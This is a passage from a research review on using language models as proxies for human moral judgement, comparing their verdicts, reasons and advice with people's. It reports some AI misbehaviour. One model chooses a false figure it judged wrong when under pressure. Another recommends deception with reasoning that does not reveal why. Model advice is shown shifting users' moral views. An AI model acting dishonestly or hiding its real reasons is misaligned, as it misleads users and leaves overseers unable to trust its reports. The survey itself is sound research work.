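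## When models and people agree, is it for the same reasons?

Psychologists who run experiments on moral judgement usually want to know why people approve of an act as well as whether they do, so they also ask what respondents believe about the person who acted and that person's motives. The finding is then a relationship between those beliefs and the verdict, for example that people think worse of a whistleblower when they suspect spite. A model could predict every verdict in such an experiment and still be wrong about why people reached them.

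### The whistleblower's motives

Wu and Dreher looked for this problem in the physician study mentioned earlier. In the scenario, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for services patients never received, and either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents read one version and used a six-point scale to rate 12 statements about Bauer's motives, such as "wanted to help others", and 16 about Bauer's character. The human ratings came from an existing dataset with two samples, of 125 and 742 people.

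The five models, all released in 2024 or 2025, ranked Bauer's character in the four versions much as people did. Each model's ratings correlated at 0.90 or higher with the smaller sample's averages, though each correlation rests on only four averages. The table shows how the ratings from the models and the smaller sample changed when Bauer reported the fraud in any of the three ways instead of keeping quiet.

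| | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

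People thought better of Bauer when Bauer reported the fraud, but they did not rate Bauer's wish to help others any higher. Every model rated that wish higher. The estimate from the smaller human sample is imprecise, because only 30 people in it read the version in which Bauer keeps quiet, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 0.48, which is below the smallest increase for any model. The change in the larger sample was also close to zero (about −0.08).

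Part of the difference comes from the version in which Bauer went to the press. People saw slightly more wish to help when Bauer went to the hospital or the authorities, and less when Bauer went to the press. In the press version, they also suspected Bauer of wanting to harm or humiliate somebody. Their average hostility rating was 3.68, while the models' ratings ranged from 1.32 to 2.63.

Rescaling the models' ratings wouldn't help here, although it can correct a model that only exaggerates. Shrinking the ratings enough to remove the increase in helpful motives would also remove the increase in character ratings, which the models got right.

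The links between the ratings also differed. Among people who read the same version and gave the same ratings for the other motives, character ratings were about 0.14 points lower for each extra point of perceived hostility. For most of the models, they were between 0.07 points lower and 0.01 points higher. A researcher who used the models as proxies for people would conclude that suspected spite hardly affects a whistleblower's reputation. The links could be weaker partly because the models gave many ratings at or near the maximum, and ratings that barely vary can't show strong links.

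Wu and Dreher tested one story in English with five models and did not preregister their analyses. Respondents rated motives and character together, so the links between these ratings do not show that either people or models inferred the motive before judging the character. The simulated respondents differed only in age, gender and student status. People in the larger human sample read that they had heard about the fraud some time afterwards, and they gave Bauer 0.34 points less credit for a sense of duty than people in the smaller sample did. The models' ratings hardly changed when the models received the same wording and personas of similar ages. But the researchers had also recruited the two human samples differently, so nobody knows what caused the difference between them.

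### The same verdict with a different reason

Another way to compare reasons is to ask for them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* had people and seven models judge 500 short items from ETHICS, a public collection of moral test questions, with three people judging each item. For three of the five question types, the people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

The study measured the overlap between two respondents' reasons by dividing the number of reasons they shared by the number of distinct reasons either had chosen. If one picks harm and disrespect and the other picks harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one third. For everyday wrongdoing, the average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people. For excuses for not doing one's duty, the figures were 0.24 and 0.27. People's reasons therefore overlapped only a little less with models' reasons than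 with one another's. The three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, were much more alike, with average overlaps of 0.69 and 0.48 respectively for the two sets of items.

Stronger evidence of a difference is that models systematically chose some reasons more often than people did and others less often. In everyday cases, respect made up 26% of these three models' choices and 18% of people's, while people cited honesty and promise-keeping more often. For excuses, people chose promise-keeping more than any other principle, at 27% of their choices, and models chose it far less. This fits the narrower range of values that Russo and colleagues found in models' explanations of everyday dilemmas.

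People and models differed most on why a bad excuse was bad. People most often called it irrelevant to the duty (38%), whereas the models most often called it morally wrong (56% to 57%). In one item, a driver is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says he isn't, because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant, while all the models marked it as morally wrong.

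The two reasons lead to different verdicts if the driver says he borrowed the car from his sister. That excuse is just as irrelevant, but borrowing the car wasn't wrong. A model whose verdict depended on the theft would have no reason to reject the excuse.

In another item, a dog owner says he doesn't need to walk the dog soon because he walked it yesterday. Several models also called this excuse morally wrong, although it involves no theft. They may have used "morally wrong" as a general label for bad excuses, in which case the gap partly reflects how they interpreted the label. The human answers are also limited because they came from a pool of only five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds.

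Even within this study, agreement on verdicts was a poor predictor of agreement on reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons differed considerably more from people's than Claude's did.

### Agreement about blame, disagreement about the kidney

A model can also agree with people on the first steps of a judgement but differ on the last. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) adapted vignettes about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B has damaged his health, for instance by heavy drinking or smoking, and patient A has not. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

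| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behaviour? (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Would it be unfair to decide by B's behaviour? (1–7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Share giving the kidney to A | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |

Most of the models' other answers left the choice to chance. The models also preferred chance when Hosseini and colleagues asked the allocation question alone, so the preference was not caused by asking about responsibility first. Not every model preferred chance. Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose A. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human shares but gave the kidney to B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3% for people.

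This is the reverse of the earlier kidney experiments, in which people often flipped the coin and models rarely did. The wording of the option doesn't explain the change, because models still preferred chance when the researchers called it flipping a coin. Hosseini and colleagues point to the patients, who are identical here except for a feature the models don't use. Researchers therefore can't correct for indecision by assuming that models are always too decisive.

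Extended reasoning made most of the models attribute more responsibility to B, which brought their answers closer to people's, but it did not make them more likely to favour A. Researchers who asked only about responsibility in a pilot study would have concluded that the reasoning models were excellent proxies for people.

The models' position is consistent, because somebody can hold a smoker responsible for smoking and still think hospitals should not punish him for it. About 29% of the people also left the choice to chance, and Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the majority is right. But the models' answer is wrong as a prediction of what most people would do.

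Some models choose options that they themselves judge to be wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked small open models which option was right for a person in a story, then put the models in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can save her job by reporting a false waiting time. OLMo 3 7B judged honesty to be right, but chose the false figure in 20 of 32 runs. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, it usually chose an option it had judged wrong. This may be partly because the model could reason before judging but had to choose with a single letter, although the mismatch was smaller when the story contained no pressure to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar mismatch, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which a different developer had post-trained from the same base model. People also fail to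 do what they think is right, but the study had no human respondents, so we don't know whether any of these models fails in the same situations as people do.

### Reasons at Kohlberg's highest stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages. In his best-known dilemma, people judge whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that he can't afford in order to save his dying wife. A person's stage depends on their reasons, not their verdict, so people at the same stage can disagree about the theft.

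For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers to six dilemmas, including this one, from 13 models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The table gives their results beside the approximate human shares they used for comparison. The example reasons are invented.

| Stage | Example of a reason | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | He would go to prison | 0% | 5% |
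| 2. Self-interest | He needs her at home | 1% | 10% |
| 3. Others' expectations | A good husband would do it | 3% | 15% |
| 4. Law and order | Society depends on people obeying the law | 10% | 50% |
| 5. Rights and social contract | Nobody would agree to laws that put profit above life | 55% | 15% |
| 6. Universal principles | Every human life matters more than property | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6, which Kohlberg called post-conventional, account for 86% of the models' answers and about 20% of people's. Small models scored nearly as high as large ones. Telling a model to answer as a moral philosopher raised its average stage only from 5.2 to 5.6. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that post-training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally comes before it.

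Kasat and colleagues' human baseline is weakly sourced. They cite the Moral Machine study and the wider literature on moral development, but the Moral Machine recorded whom people would save, not their reasons. Older research does support the general pattern. In a study of American males aged 10 to 24, shown in Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, Stage 4 became more common with age and Stage 5 was rare. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) also reports that interviewers have rarely found post-conventional reasoning in any country.

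But Rest and colleagues treat the rarity of post-conventional thinking as a problem with the interviews. To score highly, a person has to come up with an argument and put it into words, which is harder than recognising a good one. They prefer the Defining Issues Test, in which respondents rate and rank ready-made considerations and post-conventional thinking is less rare. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports that ChatGPT scored comparably to undergraduates on a short test of this kind. The study used one older model and three dilemmas, but its result suggests that some of the gap between models and people is due to a difference in fluency.

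Psychologists also dispute whether the stages measure maturity. Critics have argued that Kohlberg's scheme favours men, Western cultures or liberal politics. Rest and colleagues defend a revised version, but they too distrust interviews. They note that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. If the highest stages are partly a style of speech, a model can reach them by learning that style. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge a related circularity, since post-training may reward the same talk of rights and dignity that characterises the top stages.

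The scoring adds to the doubt because three models, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, assigned the stages, and no person checked them. Their average scores were close (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35), but similar averages don't show that they agreed about individual answers, and all three could have scored answers too highly for using elevated vocabulary. The researchers could have tested this by having the same models score answers written by people. If ordinary people's answers had also scored above 5, most of the contrast would have disappeared.

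Kasat and colleagues also report that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, combined high-stage reasons with lower-stage actions. This is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons and a given action can follow from almost any of them. The more secure finding is about language. Models defend their verdicts in terms that few people use unprompted, so a study of how ordinary people justify themselves shouldn't take its examples from a model. (Whether experts find the models' reasoning good is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

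### Does the stated reason explain the verdict?

Comparing rationales is also difficult because a respondent's stated reason may have had no influence on the verdict. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one test, in which a researcher inserts a mistake into the reasoning and lets the model continue. If the mistake doesn't change the model's answer, the written steps did not determine it.

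*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice on dilemmas in which honesty means giving something up, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work when the truth would lose you a raise. Gemma 3 27B wrote about 1,200 words of reasoning on average before it recommended honesty or deception. The researchers cut each text off just before the recommendation and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to recommend honesty, but only 53% of the time when Gemma recommended deception, where guessing would give 50%. The texts often listed the advantages of both options without favouring either. The reasoning before the cut therefore revealed little about why Gemma recommended deception, though the decisive argument may sometimes have been in the part that the researchers removed.

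The models also recommended honesty more often after reasoning, whereas Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people became less honest when they had time to think. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the models were advising somebody else and the people were deciding for themselves. Still, researchers can't assume that telling a simulated respondent to think first has the same effect as telling a person to.

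People's explanations are not a reliable standard either. Haidt's account, in which people reason to defend their intuitions, implies this. Rest and colleagues also describe an experiment from outside morality, in which psychologists showed people irregular shapes too briefly for them to notice. The people later preferred those shapes to new ones but could not explain why. A model and a person may therefore both give the reason "because he broke a promise" but have reached their verdicts in quite different ways, and the promise may not have influenced either verdict.

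Researchers can test whether a stated reason affects a verdict by changing the fact it mentions and seeing whether the verdict changes. Hosseini and colleagues varied whether patient B could have known that his behaviour might damage his kidneys. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to patient A in 37% of cases when B knew the risk, and in 13% when B had no way of finding out. They also held B much less responsible in the second case. People's ratings hardly changed. Knowledge of the risk therefore affected the models' verdicts far more than people's.

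## Does reasoning like an expert make a model a better adviser and a worse proxy?

A model that talks about rights and social contracts far more than most people do is a poor stand-in for them. But someone who asks it whether to report a colleague may prefer that kind of reasoning. Developers train assistants to give considered, balanced answers, which may improve their advice while making them less like the people researchers want them to represent.

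An adviser should leave out much of what a proxy has to reproduce, such as careless answers and unexplained changes of mind. But the two jobs don't have to conflict. A good doctor can recommend a treatment and also predict how many patients will refuse it. A model trained to give advice might still be able to predict ordinary people's judgements when asked.

A direct test would be to train two assistants from one base model, giving one of them extra training in careful moral advice. Both would then advise on new dilemmas and answer a survey that people had also taken. The claim would hold only if the extra training both improved the advice and moved the survey answers further from people's. Existing studies mostly measure either the quality of a model's advice or how closely its answers match people's, so the evidence is indirect.

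### How people rate a model's advice

In an early test, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above people's, although they could tell the two apart better than chance. The human answers were weak competition. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), points out that undergraduates wrote them and that the test used only ten pairs of answers. The reply attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style.

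According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 people in a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) rated explanations from GPT-3.5 Turbo as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of a sample of Americans. Another 900 people then rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". GPT-4o scored higher on almost every measure, including correctness and trustworthiness, but not on nuance.

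In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used the same column but made the comparison fairer. They chose 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so that the model could not have seen Appiah's replies in training, and gave it a sample of his writing to imitate. The raters were online participants, business students, and a small panel of academics and clergy. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). When raters saw both, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could easily be chance.

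Labels also affected people's preferences. Of the people who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% wanted a human adviser. Of those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the advice was labelled and 46.3% when it was not.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) asked readers to guess whether a person or a machine had written an answer and to say whether they agreed with it. The answers, each a verdict with a short justification, came from 30 people and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the human answers appeared alongside those from text-davinci-002, and 71% of the time with text-davinci-003. Long answers without typing errors or the word "I" made them suspect a machine. Readers also agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of the actual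 source.

The later model was easier to recognise as a machine, but in dilemmas about harming somebody directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge, readers agreed more with its answers than with people's. The claim predicts both results.

Some of this agreement may have come from the model's uniform verdicts, because Garcia and colleagues averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification. Suppose 70% of people think pushing the man is wrong. On average, a reader will agree with a randomly chosen person's verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and 70% of the time with a model that always calls it wrong. The model gets more agreement because it never gives the minority's answer, even if its reasons are no better. A researcher who used it as a proxy would learn nothing about the 30% who disagree.

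### Persuasive advice can be wrong

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had GPT-4o write advice for both sides of everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read either selfish or generous advice. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than those who read the generous advice, whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or a philosopher. Since the same model could persuade people in either direction, its persuasiveness doesn't show which advice was right.

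The second experiment tested whether people discount an adviser with a bad record. Landes and colleagues gave 490 people a chatbot secretly instructed to be either useful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated its advice 71 points lower than the useful version's on a 100-point scale, yet when both versions then gave the same advice about a dilemma, the useless one changed people's minds just as much. In a third experiment, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none, although absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive.

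If people accept advice because it looks good enough, their ratings are weak evidence that it is sound. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point about the comparison with Appiah. He told Scientific American that such hard dilemmas have no clear right answers against which to check a crowd's ratings.

Some faults in a model's moral advice can be identified without knowing the right answer. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models preferred doing nothing to taking action, more strongly than people do. The models also favoured either "yes" or "no" as an answer, a bias people did not share. A model that favours "no" may give that answer both to a user who asks whether to report a colleague and to one who asks whether to keep quiet about the same offence, so at least one of them gets bad advice. This bias makes the model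 both a worse adviser and a worse proxy, so a model that differs from people isn't necessarily reasoning like an expert.

### Finding the facts that matter

Kilov and colleagues divided moral skill into five tasks: spotting the relevant facts, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what else one would need to know. Their first experiment used 12 published vignettes. Six models and four to six lay respondents answered each one, and the researchers picked the best of the lay answers. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

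To combine these choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score. If two competitors have scores *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

On a scale where the lay answers score zero, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for spotting relevant facts, so raters would prefer its answer to the lay one about 58% of the time. GPT-4o beat the lay answers on four of the five tasks, and no model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any task.

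Published vignettes, however, make the morally relevant facts easy to find, because they are short and contain little else. Someone asking for advice may mention the crucial fact in the middle of a long story. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore wrote 12 new cases based on unpublished narratives and removed morally loaded words. They also added irrelevant details, according to an earlier version of the paper by Kilov and colleagues. A new group of 586 people compared the answers.

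The table shows how often raters would prefer each model's answer to the lay one for spotting relevant facts, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

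Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than the lay answers at weighing the facts. No model was clearly better or worse than those answers at explaining why facts mattered or reaching a conclusion, but Gemini was better at noticing missing information.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard vignettes overestimate models' moral competence. This is plausible, but each experiment had its own 12 hand-picked lay answers. If those in the second happened to be better, the models' scores would have fallen even if their answers were just as good. The raters also differed, with most living in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second.

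The second experiment included professional philosophers, who did no better than the lay respondents on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with such cases, just as it doesn't protect philosophers from the effects of question order. But the comparison favoured the lay side, because it used the best of about five lay answers to each case and the best of only three from philosophers. The raters were also laypeople, and may not have recognised expert reasoning. On average, 73% of them chose the more popular answer in a pair, compared with about 64% if everyone had chosen at random. The chance figure is above 50% because one answer usually gets more votes in a group of eight or nine raters, even when they choose at random.

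This makes the ratings of model advice harder to interpret. If lay raters do not prefer philosophers' answers to other people's, their preference for a model's answer is not evidence that the model reasons like a philosopher.

### Were the expert tests too strict?

*MoReBench* scores models against criteria that experts wrote in advance, instead of using popularity ratings. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning.

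Zhu and Lazar replied that the test underestimates models. Their comparison of checklists, described earlier, showed that models include most of the experts' points when given the same task as the experts. In 100 cases, the checklists of 11 models contained 5,748 points that the experts had missed and lacked 2,542 that the experts had included.

About 45% of the models' extra points, the largest group, concerned how to think about a dilemma, such as describing it in a balanced way or suggesting practical steps. Models made 2,559 extra points of this kind, and experts made 542. Experts made slightly more extra points than models about consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878). Much of the models' lead therefore comes from good habits that would suit almost any dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar accept that philosophers may dispute whether all of these count as moral considerations.

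Their other objection is that many expert criteria were too demanding. Some required two things at once, such as a solution that is "suitable and humane", so an answer that met only one could fail. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the 11,450 criteria they examined as breaking *MoReBench*'s own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the new versions. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

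The complaint about double requirements is fair, but looser criteria are easier for every model to meet. Under the looser criteria, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 and the far smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0. Either moral analysis needs little of what large models add, or the revised test no longer measures the difficult part. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it. Nobody scored free-form answers written by people, so we don't know whether a philosopher would get 70 or 95.

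The two studies are compatible. Recent models can list the considerations that matter in a neatly written case, even when their ordinary answers leave some out. That doesn't show they would find the same considerations in a rambling story, or give them the right weight.

### Which expert should a model match?

An early program called MedEthEx illustrates a problem with using experts as the standard. A medical ethicist trained it by judging cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment, and rating how strongly each of four duties applied: respecting the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being fair. The program then worked out a rule that reproduced her judgements. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that the program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. It could predict only its own trainer's judgements, and other ethicists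 might disagree with her about cases, principles or whole theories.

Comparing a model with Appiah's column has the same weakness, as does Du and colleagues' use of one agreed opinion per case. If a model's answer differs from Appiah's, it may be wrong, or it may match the answer of an equally good philosopher.

It would be better to ask several experts separately and see how often they agree. If two ethicists give the same verdict in 70% of cases, a model that agrees with each of them 70% of the time is as close to them as they are to each other. A good adviser should explain the disagreement in cases that divide the experts. A model that gives the same confident verdict every time it is asked about such a case may resemble one expert while misrepresenting experts as a group.

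### Is there a trade-off?

Experiments that vary how much a model reasons give mixed results. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, extended reasoning brought models closer to people's views about responsibility but further from their choice of patient. In Takemoto's driverless-car scenarios, models that reasoned at length were closer to human judgements than other models of the same size. The two models closest to the forum verdicts collected by Russo and colleagues, o1 and o3-mini, were also reasoning models. So careful reasoning does not generally move a model away from the average human verdict.

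The case for a trade-off is stronger when a study needs to capture how much people's verdicts vary. A good adviser can recommend the same action to everyone in the same situation, and a survey of its recommendations would then show no disagreement. In the scenarios that bin Ahmad and Takemoto used, GPT-4 spared humans over animals more consistently than people did. Somebody who thinks a car should always save the human could regard GPT-4 as the better adviser for this reason. None of these studies compared versions of a model that differed only in their training to give advice, so they can't show that such training caused the loss of variation.

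### When advice changes the people

An adviser may also change the opinions that a proxy is supposed to predict. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to argue either from moral duties or from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone again.

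In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater benefit. In the other ten, a similar act does not, so both utilitarian and duty-based views reject it. Each person receives two scores. The utilitarian score, *U*, is the share of harmful acts the person rejects in the second set minus the share they reject in the first. The duty score is the share they reject in the first set divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects five of the ten acts in the first set and nine of the ten in the second has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a duty score of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

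The table gives the average scores after the researchers had rescaled them, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty score, people who talked to the duty-based model | −0.23 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.37 (0.94) |
| Utilitarian score, people who talked to the utilitarian model | −0.24 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.44 (1.05) |

About 72% of the first increase and 81% of the second remained after two weeks. In each group, the other score did not change significantly, so simply seeing the dilemmas again does not explain the result. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their previous answers.

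A second experiment, with 274 Americans, looked for effects on other topics. The duty-based model again raised people's duty scores, compared with a group that had talked to no model. The researchers estimated that this increase made people less willing to vote for each of 11 new policies, including abortion rights and the death penalty, by 0.22 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the utilitarian model. These estimates depend on the link between duty scores and voting intentions, which may have other causes because the experiment did not randomly assign duty scores.

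The experiments found no evidence that lasting shifts like these reduce the diversity of opinion that models already fail to reproduce. The standard deviations in the table were larger at the end than at the beginning, so people who had talked to the same model differed from one another at least as much as before.

Verdicts on a particular case can still become more uniform. Suppose people are evenly divided over an act, and advice from a widely used model leads 20% of all of them to switch from accepting it to rejecting it. The split becomes 70 to 30, and the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree falls from 50% to 42%. If only 30% had rejected the act at first, the same change would produce an even split and more disagreement. Advice therefore narrows opinion when many people consult similar models and the advice supports the verdict that is already popular.

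Models and their users may also influence each other's moral views. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The paper also suggests that a model could pick up its users' moral leanings and reinforce them through its advice. If that happens, human samples will increasingly include people whose views a model has helped to form. A model could then appear to become a more accurate proxy without improving, because people had moved towards its answers.

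## Why are model answers so uniform, and can they be made to vary as people's do?

Models' answers are far more uniform than people's. The most likely reason is post-training, much of which rewards the answers that human raters like best. This can turn a moderate preference among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. People who consult the same models may also come to agree with one another more often.

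### How preference training narrows the answers

Suppose a base model, asked about the boy who skipped the queue, answers "wrong" 60% of the time and "acceptable" 40% of the time. To turn it into an assistant, developers show raters pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score called its reward. Then they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards, but subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the base model. Without the penalty, the model might produce strange text that happens to score well.

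Let p₀ be the base model's probability of answering "wrong" and p the trained model's. If "wrong" earns the reward r₁, "acceptable" earns r₂, and the penalty has the weight w, training tries to maximise

p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂ − w [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The first two terms are the average reward. The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time from the base model instead of from people. At the best value of p, a small change brings no further gain, so the derivative is zero:

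r₁ − r₂ − w [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] = 0

Rearranging this gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/w)

Training therefore multiplies the odds between the two answers by *e* raised to the reward difference divided by the penalty weight. In the example, the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the reward difference is 1 and the weight is 0.25, training multiplies them by e⁴, which is about 54.6. The new odds are about 82 to 1, so the model now answers "wrong" 98.8% of the time and "acceptable" 1.2%.

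Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Kilov and colleagues also used to combine their raters' choices. Under that formula, a reward difference of 1 means 73% of raters prefer the higher-reward answer, and a difference of 0.2 means 55% do. The table shows how often the trained model would answer "wrong" in each case, again starting from 60%.

| Raters preferring "wrong" | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.25 | Penalty weight 0.05 |
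|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 77% | 98.8% |
| 73% | 80% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

With a small enough penalty, a bare majority of raters has the same effect as a large one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes a general risk that such training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference in the model. The formula would remove the other verdict just as thoroughly if the raters did not disagree about the boy at all, but preferred the "wrong" answers because those were better explained.

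These percentages assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Developers stop earlier, combine several methods and reward many qualities, so nobody can calculate a commercial model's answers this way. But the formula explains why a model's answers can be nearly unanimous even when the views in its training text and among its raters were not.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't bring the disagreement back

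If training has sharpened the odds, raising the temperature flattens them. At a temperature of 4, the odds of 82 to 1 shrink to their fourth root, about 3 to 1, or 75% against 25%. The answers are then more varied, but still less so than the original 60 to 40.

A temperature of about 10.9 would restore the original split in this example. But on a vignette where the base model had been split 80 to 20 and the reward difference was the same, that temperature would give about 62 to 38. If the raters had preferred "acceptable" in the original example, the trained model would answer "wrong" only 2.7% of the time. Raising the temperature would bring this figure closer to 50% but never above it, so the base model's majority answer would remain in the minority.

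To match the proportions of human answers, a researcher would need a different temperature for each vignette, and to choose each temperature, they would already have to know those proportions.

Raising the temperature also has a practical limit, because the setting applies to every word of a reply. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced gibberish at temperature 2.

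### Models before and after post-training

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement and tested them during training to see the narrowing happen. The questions were about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism against collectivism. An invented example is whether to accept a job abroad or stay near one's parents. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six dimensions, and left all the questions about work and family out of training to see whether the effect would spread to new topics.

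With the simplest method, in which the model learns to copy a given answer, all three models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions well before completing one pass through the training set. This happened even when the original model had leaned the other way. The models were trained only on multiple-choice questions, but they also came to favour the trained side when they answered in their own words.

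The second effect matters more for using models as proxies. At first, the models could take either side when told to. As training went on, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer whatever the instruction said, and more so when the penalty for drifting was weaker. They had usually stopped recognising which answer expressed the other view, so they were rarely just refusing to give it. Llama 3.1 almost never followed both instructions at this point, but after a little extra training in recognising both views, it did so on over 90% of new questions and largely kept its trained default. Some of this recovery may reflect the similar wording of the two tasks. The experiment also rewarded one side of one dimension at a time, which is far cruder than how commercial assistants are trained.

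Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models as their developers had released them. They assembled records of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' answers. In almost every comparison, a base model predicted these answers better than its post-trained version did. The average difference was small (Cohen's d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason). But it grew over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving.

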